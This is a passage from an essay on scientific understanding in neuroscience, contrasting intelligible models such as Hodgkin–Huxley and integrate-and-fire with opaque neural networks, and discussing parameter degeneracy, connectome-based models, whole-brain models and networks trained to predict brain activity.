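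De Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* adds that understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that a just-so story, invented to fit the facts, could meet all these requirements. De Regt also accepts, as van Fraassen did, that in some contexts a flagpole's shadow explains its height. The test is therefore better at showing whether someone can use an explanation than whether the explanation is good.

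Someone who knows how a squid's axon produces a spike can work out in a few seconds how a drug that blocks the axon's potassium channels would change it. The drug doesn't affect the inflow of sodium, so the voltage should still rise sharply. But without the outflow of potassium, the spike should last longer and the dip below rest should disappear. In 1957 Ichiji Tasaki and Susumu Hagiwara injected squid axons with tetraethylammonium, which blocks these channels, and recorded spikes with long plateaus.

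The quick answer can also be wrong. With the potassium conductance set to zero, the 1952 equations have only one steady state, about 64 millivolts above rest, although it is natural to expect the voltage to sink slowly back to rest as the sodium current shuts off and charge leaks away. At the steady state h is about 0.003, which still leaves a sodium conductance of 0.32 mS/cm², close to the leak's 0.3. The voltage therefore settles roughly halfway between the leak's equilibrium potential, 10.6 millivolts above rest, and sodium's, at 115. Finding this takes a calculation, but anyone who has done it once can remember the reason and apply it to other cells.

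A network with millions of weights can also be trained on recordings to predict spikes, with the dose of the drug as one of its inputs. It may predict the plateau more accurately than the equations do. But its user has to run it to get the answer for a given dose, and does not learn the reason for that answer. If the network was instead trained on recordings without the drug, the user does not know which weights to change to represent the drug's effect.

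A user might pass the test through familiarity alone. After a few thousand runs, the user might learn what the network usually does, as forecasters learn how a weather model tends to behave, and could then state its characteristic consequences without calculating anything. De Regt and Dieks want the user to grasp how the predictions come about, but their criterion doesn't require this.

### Short descriptions

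People can work through the spike mechanism in their heads because its description is short. As Zador points out in The Transmitter, a short description can also be applied to other cases. Hubel and Wiesel's account of cells that respond to bars of light suggested how other sensory areas might work and inspired the convolutional networks used to recognise images. Drift-diffusion models, in which noisy evidence for a choice builds up until it reaches a threshold, were first used to study human judgements. They later accounted for the gradually rising activity of single neurons in part of the parietal cortex.

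A network can predict well without finding such a description. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on tens of millions of artificial orbits generated using Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' later positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to output the gravitational forces, its answers made no sense, and different subsets of the data implied different laws of gravity. Zador concludes that the network had pieced together rules of thumb that worked for the solar systems it was trained on.

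However, understanding cannot be only compression. Balmer's formula is very short, but it explains nothing about hydrogen. Preferring short theories may also lead scientists away from the truth if the truth is complicated. Thompson quotes a comparison of this preference to a broken thermometer that always reads zero, which is no guide to the temperature even when it happens to be right.

Some tasks may have no short description. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for Go. Lillicrap and Kording argue that however many rules a Go player learns, the ones left out would still improve the player's game considerably. They expect recognising objects to be more like Go. When they wrote,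 researchers could not easily shrink a network that sorts everyday photographs below about 100,000 parameters. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no general principle implies either fact. A model that recognises things as well as people do must contain a great many such facts.

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Lillicrap and Kording therefore propose that, for now, people understand a trained network best through its architecture (how the units are arranged), its objective (the error that training reduces) and its learning rule (how each weight changes in response to the error). Someone who knows these can alter the network or build one for a different problem, whereas someone who has only the trained weights can do little except run the network on its existing task. By analogy, they want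 neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. The human genome holds at most about six billion bits, many of them redundant, so the inherited rules of learning must be far simpler than everything a person has learned.

The recipe is short, but it passes de Regt and Dieks's test only for some questions, because it allows only some predictions without calculation. If every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow, a network trained only to reduce its errors will probably treat snow as a sign of a wolf. But nobody can work out from the recipe how the network will tell a cat from a dog. In *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) discussed networks for which researchers know every connection, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and all the training examples, and thought that a meaningful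 understanding of them was still missing.

The recipe provides an etiological explanation, in Siegel and Craver's sense, of how the network became accurate, but leaves open how the network works now. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find a language for describing how it works. They say we could recognise such a language because programmers could use it to write a good network directly, without training. Thompson is more hopeful, since new tools and concepts can make an unintelligible model intelligible. Researchers who try to recover algorithms from weights are looking for such tools.

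### Chirimuuta's trade-off

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that scientists in one part of the field now sacrifice understanding for better prediction. The argument concerns models of what neurons compute, such as how an intended arm movement relates to the firing of cells in the motor cortex, which helps control movement. A decoder uses this relation in reverse, working out the intended movement from recorded firing so that a paralysed person can control a cursor or robotic arm.

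The population vector algorithm, which Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues published in 1986, assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and that its firing rate varies with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the direction of the intended movement. The algorithm multiplies each preferred direction by the difference between the neuron's firing rate and its average, then adds up the results. Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and each can fire up to 10 spikes per second above or below its average. For a movement 30 degrees above rightward, the "right" neuron fires 8.7 spikes per second above average and the "up" neuron 5 above, while the "left" neuron fires 8.7 below and the "down" neuron 5 below. The sum points 17.3 units right and 10 units up, which is 30 degrees above rightward.

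The algorithm also assumes that the neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread, but in the motor cortex they aren't. If the example had a second "right" neuron, the algorithm would decode the same movement as 21 degrees. This bias mattered little in live use, and variants of the method stayed in use for nearly three decades. Anyone can see without calculating that extra firing from a "down" neuron will shift the decoded movement downward.

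Later decoders used a Kalman filter, which still assumes a linear relation between firing and movement but combines it with a continually updated prediction of the movement's path, so that noise in the recordings causes less jitter. In 2012 David Sussillo and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, one with feedback loops, to predict movement directly from neural activity. The cursor reached its targets sooner than with a Kalman filter, and a 2016 version was less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons. But the network is not based on a hypothesis about what the neurons encode, and its makers cannot describe in general terms how firing relates to the speed it predicts.

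Vision research has a similar history. Early models of cells in the retina and the primary visual cortex add up the light in different parts of the visual field, counting some parts as positive and others as negative, and convert the total into a firing rate. They predict responses to dots and bars well but not to photographs or films, and later refinements such as normalisation did not solve the problem. In 2016 a group in Surya Ganguli's laboratory trained a convolutional network on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of moving images. Even when trained only on random flicker, the network predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, which earlier models could not do.

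Chirimuuta traces the intelligibility of the older models to four features. Researchers can draw the models as wiring diagrams, the models start from a stated hypothesis about the neural code, their output is roughly proportional to their input, and the function they compute is written down. A network lacks these features because it closely matches a very complicated nonlinear function, which is also why it predicts well. Better tools for looking inside networks would make them more intelligible, but not as intelligible as the older models, because even a fully written-out function would have too many terms for anyone to see what changing one of them would do. The network also doesn't show why a cell computes this function rather than another, which efficient-coding explanations are meant to show.

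Chirimuuta expects the trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility where the real relationships are complicated and nonlinear, and where scientists need predictions outside controlled laboratory conditions. It is not expected everywhere, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, for example, is both accurate and intelligible.

### Whether understanding requires truth

This argument implies that models researchers know to be false give more understanding than models closer to the truth. Chirimuuta accepts this and takes a non-factive view, on which understanding a phenomenon does not require a true account of it. A model that copied the brain faithfully would be as hard to comprehend as the brain, so a useful one has to simplify and distort. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, likewise holds that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility, not truth.

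In a 2020 Brain Inspired interview (*BI 072 Mazviita Chirimuuta*), Chirimuuta draws on the historian Peter Dear, who describes modern science as a marriage between the wish to understand nature for its own sake and the wish to control it. The two have been joined for only a few centuries, and Chirimuuta suggests that they could separate.

A false assumption does no harm if the answer would be the same without it. Hodgkin and Huxley treated the membrane as a perfect capacitor, which it is not, but this barely affects their account of the spike. The linear model of a visual cell, however, makes false assumptions that lead to wrong answers. A scientist using it will expect more light in the cell's excitatory region to produce more firing, which is often right for a bar on a dark screen but often wrong for a photograph. The model therefore gives the scientist some understanding of how the cell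 responds to bars, but false expectations about other stimuli.

Ptolemy's astronomy is a harder case for the non-factive view. An astronomer who could picture the circles and see roughly when Mars would turn back would pass de Regt and Dieks's test, and the model fitted the observations tolerably well. But it seems that the astronomer would have understood only Ptolemy's model, not the motion of Mars, because they would have been wrong about what makes the planet appear to reverse.

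### Understanding a model and understanding with it

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner use the same distinction to argue against the trade-off. They agree that simple models are easier to understand, but consider this close to a tautology. Neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and how easily they grasp a model does not determine how much they can learn from it. On Crook and Kästner's account, people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can predict it roughly without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and intervene on it or at least say how they would.

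In their example, a quantity depends on five factors. Bob's model adds the first two, which he does perfectly in his head. Alice's model includes all five, but in her head she uses only the first four, with multipliers of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and she sometimes mixes these up. Suppose the missing multiplier is 0.1, and the factors are 10, 10, 20, 10 and 10. The true value is 34. Bob says 20. Alice says 33, or 35 if she swaps the second and third multipliers. Alice has the better grasp of the phenomenon, even though she only partly understands her model and Bob completely understands his.

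This refutes the idea that a more accurate model always gives less understanding. It does not show that a large network gives more, because Alice's model is a weighted sum of five terms, the kind of model Chirimuuta calls intelligible. Alice can leave out a factor and still come close because each factor contributes separately. In a network with millions of weights, nobody knows beforehand which parts can be ignored. Crook and Kästner themselves say that whether complex models deepen understanding is an empirical question.

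In 2022 Leo Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a working memory task, in which the networks had to remember items over a delay. In some of the networks, the strength of connections could also change briefly during the task, as it does in real synapses. Both kinds of network resisted distraction, but those with the brief changes lost performance more gradually as they lost connections, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. The researchers learned something about a possible role for these changes by comparing the two kinds of network, without having to interpret individual weights.

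Crook and Kästner add that scientists rarely depend on one model. They combine many models with diagrams, data and background knowledge, so a field can use an opaque model for prediction and a simple one for reasoning. Chirimuuta could accept this, because the trade-off would still hold between individual models, and scientists would have to decide whether to keep the intelligible ones once better predictors were available.

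Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. It makes no difference whether someone runs the model by hand or in a particular programming language. Understanding real segregation required evidence that such mild preferences affect where people live, which researchers found only many years later.

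Sullivan then compares three about equally opaque networks. One recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so they can use the network's results to explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, learned to predict 78 medical problems from the medical records of about 700,000 people. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its makers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is only weak evidence of illness. The network therefore seems to rely on doctors' decisions to order tests as well as on signs of disease.

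The third network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it distinguished gay from straight men with 91 per cent accuracy and gay from straight women with 83 per cent. Its makers took these results as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also responded to grooming and to how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

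These cases show that the link matters, but all three networks are equally opaque, so comparing them cannot show that opacity is harmless. Schelling's model is also a poor parallel, because the rule its coins follow is known, unlike the rule a trained network follows. Researchers also often cannot establish the link without finding out what a network relies on. For example, the objection to the face network depends on knowing that it used grooming. Sullivan agrees that a completely closed box would give little understanding, but thinks that existing methods, such as maps of which parts of an image influenced the output, reveal enough. Each map, however, covers only one image. In the later *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan gives opacity more weight, arguing that a model has to be more transparent when mistakes would do more harm.

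### Illusions of understanding

If understanding is an ability, people can be wrong about whether they have it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this. Participants learned a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of these, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

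*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible reason, which is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Another is that they count what they could easily look up as something they know. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, this may get worse as search engines and AI make answers easier to obtain. A scientist who can run an accurate network and get an answer to any question within seconds could make both mistakes.

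Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, apply the idea to whole fields. Scientists who rely on an AI tool may mistake its knowledge for their own. They may also study mainly the questions the tool can handle, without noticing that they have narrowed their research, and may wrongly think the tool reflects no particular point of view. Messeri and Crockett warn that if one set of methods crowds out the others, science could "produce more but understand less". They analyze these risks but do not measure how often they occur.

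Simple models can also produce illusions of understanding, which is a problem for anyone who prefers them because they are intelligible. *The Flatland Fallacy* argues that psychologists are prone to think they understand complex behaviour because they have a simple explanation of it. Finding a linear model of a visual cell easy to understand is no evidence that the cell is linear.

Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect the data. Writing a formal model makes people spell out what they think they know. Someone who was sure that an axon with blocked potassium channels would drift back to rest can find the mistake by solving the equations. De Regt and Dieks's test can be made stricter by a step like preregistration. Before running a model on each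 new case, its user writes down what they expect it to do, and then counts how often they were right. The count measures how well the user understands the model, though not whether the model is true of the brain, and it can be used on a network as easily as on an equation.

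## What biophysical detail adds, and what it leaves undetermined

In 1952, Hodgkin and Huxley described the membrane of an axon with four variables. A modern biophysical model of a cortical neuron divides the cell into hundreds of compartments that follow its branching shape and exchange current with their neighbours. Each compartment has its own channels and its own version of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. The model's parts correspond to the cell's parts, as mechanists demand, much better than those of a one-line formula do, but nobody can work through the model in their head. It isn't obvious that the extra parts also improve its predictions.

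### Simple and detailed models of mouse neurons

The leaky integrate-and-fire model treats the whole neuron as a single patch of membrane, like the one in the first section, and adds a rule for spikes:

C × dV/dt = I − V/R; when V reaches the threshold θ, the neuron fires and V returns to 0

As in that example, R is 100 megohms and C is 100 picofarads, and θ is now set to 15 millivolts above rest. The earlier current of 0.1 nanoamperes raises the voltage by only 10 millivolts, so the model never fires. At 0.2 nanoamperes, the voltage rises toward 20 millivolts above rest, crosses the threshold after 13.9 milliseconds and resets to rest, so the model fires 72 times per second. At 0.3 nanoamperes, it fires 144 times per second.

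Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*, fitted this model and four extended versions to recordings from the primary visual cortex of mice. Experimenters at the Allen Institute for Brain Science had made the recordings while injecting a randomly fluctuating current into each neuron's cell body. Teeter and colleagues fitted the models to one random sequence and tested them on another.

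Each model's score was the share of the variance in spike times that it explained, at a resolution of 10 milliseconds, divided by the share that repeated recordings of the same neuron explained in one another. The division accounts for real neurons not responding identically each time. If the repeats explained 80 per cent and the model 56 per cent, the model would score 70 per cent.

The extended versions add as many as three mechanisms. Reset rules restart the voltage after a spike from a value measured in the recordings, and make the threshold jump and then sink back. After-spike currents are two currents that each spike triggers and that fade at different speeds, as a rough substitute for slow ion channels. An adapting threshold also depends on the recent voltage. The institute's database already contained biophysical models of some of its neurons. The dendrites, the branches on which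 a neuron receives most of its input, were passive in some of these models, with only a leak, and active in others, with channels that respond to voltage.

| Model | Neurons | Median explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 645 | 70.2% |
| With reset rules | 254 | 67.7% |
| With after-spike currents | 645 | 72.4% |
| With reset rules and after-spike currents | 254 | 75.9% |
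| With all three mechanisms | 253 | 77.6% |
| Biophysical, passive dendrites | 195 | 65.1% |
| Biophysical, active dendrites | 107 | 69.3% |

The simplest model therefore scored slightly higher than the most detailed one, but the comparison was uneven. Teeter and colleagues point out that the institute had fitted the biophysical models to features of the recordings other than spike times, whereas they themselves had adjusted the threshold of every simple model to match the spikes. The medians also come from different sets of cells. And because all the current entered at the cell body, the experiment barely tested the dendrites, which contain most of the extra detail. Teeter and colleagues consider single-compartment models especially reasonable for recordings of this kind.

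Adding realism to the simple model did not always help. With the reset rules, the model followed the voltage between spikes more closely than the plain model did, but it predicted the spikes less well. Teeter and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that they measured the resets in real neurons, where after-spike currents were also flowing, and then put them into a model without those currents. The model did better with both the reset rules and the after-spike currents than with either alone.

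The extra mechanisms improved the model more for some cells than for others. Adding all three raised the median from 74.7 to 84.1 per cent for inhibitory neurons, which suppress the cells they connect to, and from 68.0 to 74.8 per cent for excitatory neurons. In one group of inhibitory neurons, the plain model already explained 93.1 per cent, so further detail could add little.

On this evidence, someone who needs only the spike times of a neuron driven at its cell body has no reason to prefer a biophysical model. Its advantage is that it connects the spikes to other measurable properties of the cell, such as its shape, internal calcium and channel gene expression. The threshold θ, by contrast, does not correspond to any single molecule or structure.

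Teeter and colleagues also used their fitted parameters to sort neurons into types. Biophysical parameters seem better suited to this because each stands for something in the cell, but they may be harder to determine. Repeating a biophysical fit with the same input can give a solution far from the first, while the simple models have a unique solution.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in a small circuit that controls stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons repeatedly fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit. The versions differed in the neurons' conductances and in the strengths of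 the synapses connecting them.

About 450,000 versions of the model, or 2 per cent, matched recordings from animals on all 15 measures checked, such as cycle length and burst timing. Some of these versions produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms although their conductances and synapses were very different.

Models with different ion channels can fit the same recording equally well. Suppose a membrane has two types of potassium channel, A and B, which open at the same voltages and equally fast. We can then determine only the sum of their conductances from a recording. If the sum is 10 units, a model with 10 units of A fits exactly as well as one with 10 units of B, or with 5 of each. More recordings of the same kind won't distinguish these models, however precise they are, but a drug that blocks only A will, because it removes all of the current in the first model, none in the second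 and half in the third.

Real channels overlap only partly, but *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* attributes the variety of equivalent circuits to this kind of overlap. It also describes how conductances in living circuits can vary several-fold while the circuits' activity stays nearly identical. When experimenters heat or cool the pyloric circuit to extremes, its rhythm breaks down, or "crashes", in different ways in different animals.

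The fitting problem therefore has two sources. Ordinary recordings may not contain enough information to identify one animal's conductances, and there may be no single set of values that all animals share. Averaging does not solve the second problem, because the average of many model neurons that all fire in the same way can fire differently from every one of them, as Jorge Golowasch and colleagues showed in 2002. For example, if a neuron works with a lot of conductance A and little of conductance B, or the reverse, it may not work at all with a medium amount of both.

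A biophysical model includes a term for the channel that a drug blocks, so its user knows what to change to simulate the drug. But two models that fit the same rhythm perfectly may make opposite predictions about whether the rhythm survives the drug. This weakens the argument that mechanistic models give more control. Until someone has tested such predictions or measured the conductances separately, a good fit shows only how the circuit could work.

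Some modellers now look for all the parameter values that fit, instead of only the best ones. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) does this for 31 conductances and synapse strengths in the crab circuit. The method simulates the circuit with many random settings, then trains a neural network to estimate from the activity how probable each combination of settings is. A continuous path of settings connected two very different circuits, and the rhythm hardly changed along it. Changing the settings in certain other directions soon disrupted the rhythm. The black-box network helps to show how loosely a recording constrains the parameters of a mechanistic model.

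Researchers can also look for conclusions that do not depend on the exact parameter values. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) asked whether the rhythm is more sensitive to changes in the neurons' own channels or in the synapses between them. Their model has three neurons with nine currents each, connected by seven synapses. They generated 100 versions with different parameters but similar rhythms, then disturbed each one. The rhythm withstood changes in the synapses better than changes in the channels. If such a result holds throughout a varied collection, we can reasonably expect it in a real crab without knowing which version the crab most resembles, provided that the equations are right.

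### A deep network for one neuron

In the test on mouse neurons, all the input arrived at the cell body, but in the brain it arrives as spikes at thousands of synapses, mostly on the dendrites. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London asked how complicated a neuron is under those conditions. They sent random spikes to synapses all over a biophysical model of a large layer 5 neuron from rat cortex and recorded when it fired. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output to the millisecond from the same incoming spikes. Accurate predictions required a network with five to eight layers.

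They next removed the NMDA receptors from the biophysical model and trained new networks to imitate it. One hidden layer between input and output was now enough. An NMDA receptor is a channel at excitatory synapses that passes much current only if it has received a chemical signal from the sending neuron and the voltage around it is already raised. Inputs that reach the same stretch of dendrite at about the same time therefore amplify one another, and their joint effect can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects. A shallow network has difficulty imitating many such local interactions.

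The physical detail made this experiment possible. Beniaguev, Segev and London could trace most of the complexity to NMDA receptors because the biophysical model had a separate term for them, which they could delete. The trained copy's weights reproduce the receptors' effect, but nobody could have switched the receptors off by editing it, because it has no separate term for them.

The number of layers means less than it seems to, because it depends on what the layers consist of. The networks in this study had to reconstruct the neuron's memory of earlier inputs from a long stretch of past spikes. Aaron Spieler and colleagues later built a unit with slowly leaking memories of its own, much like a membrane, and it matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 parameters. The result also depends on how accurate the biophysical model is, since the study used a simulated neuron. Nobody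 has made the same test on a living one, which would require control over every synapse.

In *Multitask learning of a biophysically-detailed neuron model*, Verhellen, Beshkov and colleagues (2024) tried to copy more of such a cell. Their networks received 100 milliseconds of a layer 5 neuron's synaptic input and past voltages, and predicted the next voltage in all 639 of its compartments. The best network had 12 million parameters and a typical error of 3.8 millivolts, while the voltages varied by about 13 millivolts. It failed to predict directly whether the neuron would fire, although its predicted voltages showed spikes. It also reproduced a calcium spike, a long-lasting rise in voltage in the upper dendrites that sets off several ordinary spikes.

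These copies are meant to be fast. A standard simulator took about a second on one processor core to simulate 100 milliseconds of one neuron's activity, so a thousand neurons would take about 1,000 seconds. On a graphics processor, the fastest network simulated a thousand neurons for the same period in 11 seconds, but it was less accurate than the best network, which took 365 seconds.

Replacing the detailed mechanistic model with its black-box copy makes the system harder to understand. The detailed model repeats a few types of equation across a measured shape, whereas the copy uses 12 million numbers whose individual meanings nobody knows. In this case the detailed model is also the shorter description, and the copy is a convenience for people who already have the detailed model.

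### Training models that have physical parts

Modellers have long fitted biophysical models by trying many parameter values and keeping the ones that work, but this is impractical with thousands of parameters. Jaxley, a simulator that Michael Deistler and colleagues published in 2025, lets researchers fit these models the way artificial networks are trained, by calculating how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. Deistler's team used it to fit neuron models to voltage and calcium recordings, sometimes far more efficiently than with earlier methods. They also trained a 100,000-parameter network of branching neurons to classify images.

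A model trained in this way has mechanistic equations, but nearly all its parameter values are fitted. The image-classifying network shows that neurons with realistic parts can do the task, but it is weak evidence about the parameter values in any animal, because the task doesn't require conductances like those of a real brain. Faster fitting doesn't make the solution unique, but it makes it practical to fit the same model many times from different starting values and see how far the solutions diverge.

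Measuring more of the system also narrows down the possibilities. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually reconstructed from electron microscope images of thin slices of tissue. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used the measured connections of 64 cell types to build a model of the fruit fly's visual system. A connectome does not show how quickly each type of neuron responds, how active it is at rest or how strong a single synapse is. They set these 734 unknown numbers by training the model to detect motion in films. Although they did not fit the model to any recordings of neural activity, its neurons behaved much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies, including the cells known to respond to motion in one direction.

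This is a strong reason to match a model's parts to the brain's. An unconstrained network trained on the same films could have detected motion without any unit corresponding to a particular fly neuron. Each unit in the fly model does correspond to one, so experimenters can check the model's predictions cell by cell. However, when Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model from different starting values, the versions did not all reach the same solution, and some predictions differed between them.

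In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how much a connectome generally determines about neural activity. They used a "teacher" network to represent the brain and gave a "student" network the same connections but different neuron properties. Then they trained the student to reproduce the teacher's output. In networks with feedback loops, the student often learned the task while its neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's. The same wiring allowed many patterns of activity because a neuron's effect on the others also depends on how readily it fires.

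Matching the student to recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons usually removed the ambiguity, because the student's remaining neurons then matched the teacher's too. This is encouraging for experimenters, who can record from some neurons in a mapped circuit but rarely from all of them. It also helps explain the success with the fly. Lappalainen and colleagues found in simulations that wiring predicts activity better when each neuron connects to only a few others, as in real brains. They had also reduced the number of unknowns by giving all neurons of a type the same properties.

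### Models of whole brains

No one can measure the wiring of a living person's brain neuron by neuron. Models of the whole human brain therefore divide it into regions, often around a hundred, and describe the average activity of each with a few equations. Modellers take the connections between regions from a brain scan that traces bundles of nerve fibres, then adjust the free parameters until the simulated activity resembles a functional MRI recording, which measures changes in blood oxygen. They usually try to match functional connectivity, a table of how strongly the signals from each pair of regions rise and fall together.

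Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation*, questioned the assumption in nearly all such models that more activity in one region can only increase activity in the regions it connects to. They represented each region as an oscillator, a mathematical unit whose activity tends to rise and fall repeatedly, and fitted the strength of every known connection separately. When they also allowed negative connections, the correlation between simulated and measured functional connectivity rose from 0.42 to 0.87 for the average of 100 people, from 0.65 to 0.87 in macaques, and from 0.74 to 0.95 in mice.

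We would expect a better fit, because the search with negative connections includes every model that the stricter search allows. Two other results are more convincing. Models with negative connections that were fitted to one person also resembled other people's recordings more closely, which overfitting alone would not produce. How regions drifted in and out of synchrony also became more realistic, although Luppi and colleagues had not fitted the models to it.

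In the human models, about a quarter of the connections came out negative. A negative connection could be a long fibre that inhibits its target, or one that excites inhibitory neurons there. Luppi and colleagues add that transmission delays could produce the same effect, as could differences in how blood flow and blood volume contribute to the scanner's signal. The model thus identifies two real regions and the sign of the influence between them, but not the mechanism. The oscillators are also phenomenological, because nothing in them represents a neuron or a channel.

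Biophysical versions replace the oscillators with equations for populations of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Researchers have fitted such models individually to several hundred people. One aim is to use each model as a digital twin, to simulate experiments that researchers could not run on the person. Another is to estimate quantities that are hard to measure in a living brain, such as the balance between excitation and inhibition in a region.

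A large sample can show whether such an estimate changes with age or differs between patients and healthy people, but not, by itself, whether the parameter measures what it is named after. If stronger inhibition and weaker connections between regions have nearly the same effect on functional connectivity, the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other in every brain in the sample, just as it does with two similar potassium channels. A better test would be to scan people before and after they take a drug known to strengthen inhibition. If the parameter measures inhibition, its fitted value should rise and the other parameters should hardly change.

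### A simulation with every part in place

The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme led by Henry Markram, tried to include as much detail as possible in its model. In 2015 Markram and colleagues published a digital reconstruction of about 0.3 cubic millimetres of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. It contained some 31,000 neurons of 207 types and about 37 million synapses. Each neuron had a branching shape and its own ion channels.

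The team recorded and traced a sample of neurons, then used rules to infer most of these parts. For example, it placed synapses at some of the points where the branches of two model neurons came close together. The reconstruction is therefore a detailed hypothesis about a typical piece of cortex, and no individual rat has that circuit.

The simulated tissue reproduced several earlier experiments to which the team had not tuned it. When the team lowered the calcium concentration around the cells, the activity also switched sharply from synchronised bursts to irregular firing, a behaviour nobody had built in. Calcium makes synapses release their chemical signals more readily, so one might guess that neurons with less of it would influence one another less and fall out of step, but the team had to run the simulation to find out why the change is abrupt and at what concentration it should happen.

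Every term in a simulation can correspond to a named biological part, and the simulation can still be opaque. A user can look up the voltage in any branch at any moment, just as they can look up any weight in a trained network. In either case, they can't tell from the values alone which ones matter. By de Regt and Dieks's standard, users understand the simulation only as far as they can anticipate what it will do.

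Named parts make a biophysical model's opacity easier to reduce. A researcher who suspects that one type of inhibitory neuron causes an effect can silence it in the model, repeat the run with exactly the same input and compare the two runs, which is impossible in living tissue. In a trained network, the researcher would first have to find out which units, if any, play the same role as that type of neuron. However, each run answers only one question, which the researcher must first think to ask.

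Researchers have also used large simulations to find out which details they can drop. In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute published a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex in two versions with the same connections. One version used branching biophysical neurons, and the other used integrate-and-fire neurons of the kind Teeter and colleagues had fitted. For the questions Billeh's team investigated, the two versions gave similar distributions of firing rates.

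Christian Rössert and colleagues had done something similar with the Blue Brain reconstruction in 2016. They replaced each neuron with an extended integrate-and-fire model, moved its synapses to the cell body, and smoothed the incoming currents to imitate their passage along the dendrites. The simplified circuit behaved much like the original near the level of activity for which they had fitted the replacements. Because they had the detailed circuit to compare with, they could establish that most of the dendritic detail mattered only through the smoothing under those conditions.

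## Networks trained to predict brain activity

Networks trained to predict brain activity start from the stimulus, unlike the models in the previous section, which start from membranes, channels and synapses. A network receives the picture, film or sound that an animal or person saw or heard, and predicts what an electrode, microscope or scanner recorded from the brain. Its makers judge it mainly by how closely its predictions match the recordings.

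*Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex with Deep Learning* distinguishes two ways to build a model that predicts neural responses. In the task-driven approach, researchers take a network already trained on another task, such as recognising objects in photographs, and use its units to predict the responses of neurons. In the data-driven approach, they train the whole network on pairs of stimuli and recorded responses.

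### Networks trained on a task

The task-driven approach goes back to a 2014 study by Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues. Monkeys looked at 5,760 pictures of objects such as cars, faces and fruit against unrelated backgrounds while electrodes recorded from two areas on the brain's pathway for recognising objects. These were V4 and the next stage, the inferior temporal cortex, at the end of the pathway. The researchers compared many networks and found that those better at categorising objects also better predicted the activity of inferior temporal neurons.

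One network learned to sort objects as accurately as possible without using the neural recordings or the pictures shown during them. Its top layer predicted about half of the explainable variance in the inferior temporal cortex, and the layer below predicted V4 best. The V4 match is more striking because training rewarded only correct sorting at the top layer, so nothing required the layer below to resemble the brain.

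In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues turned this comparison into a public ranking called Brain-Score. A network's score was the average of how well it predicted activity in V4, how well it predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, and how closely its mistakes in recognising objects resembled people's. Networks that recognised objects better tended to score higher, but only up to about 70 per cent accuracy on a standard set of photographs.

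Networks first trained on another task have been less useful for predicting brain activity in mice. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses* cites a finding that starting from such a network brought little benefit, and names a data-driven model as the best for mice at the time.

### How the scores work

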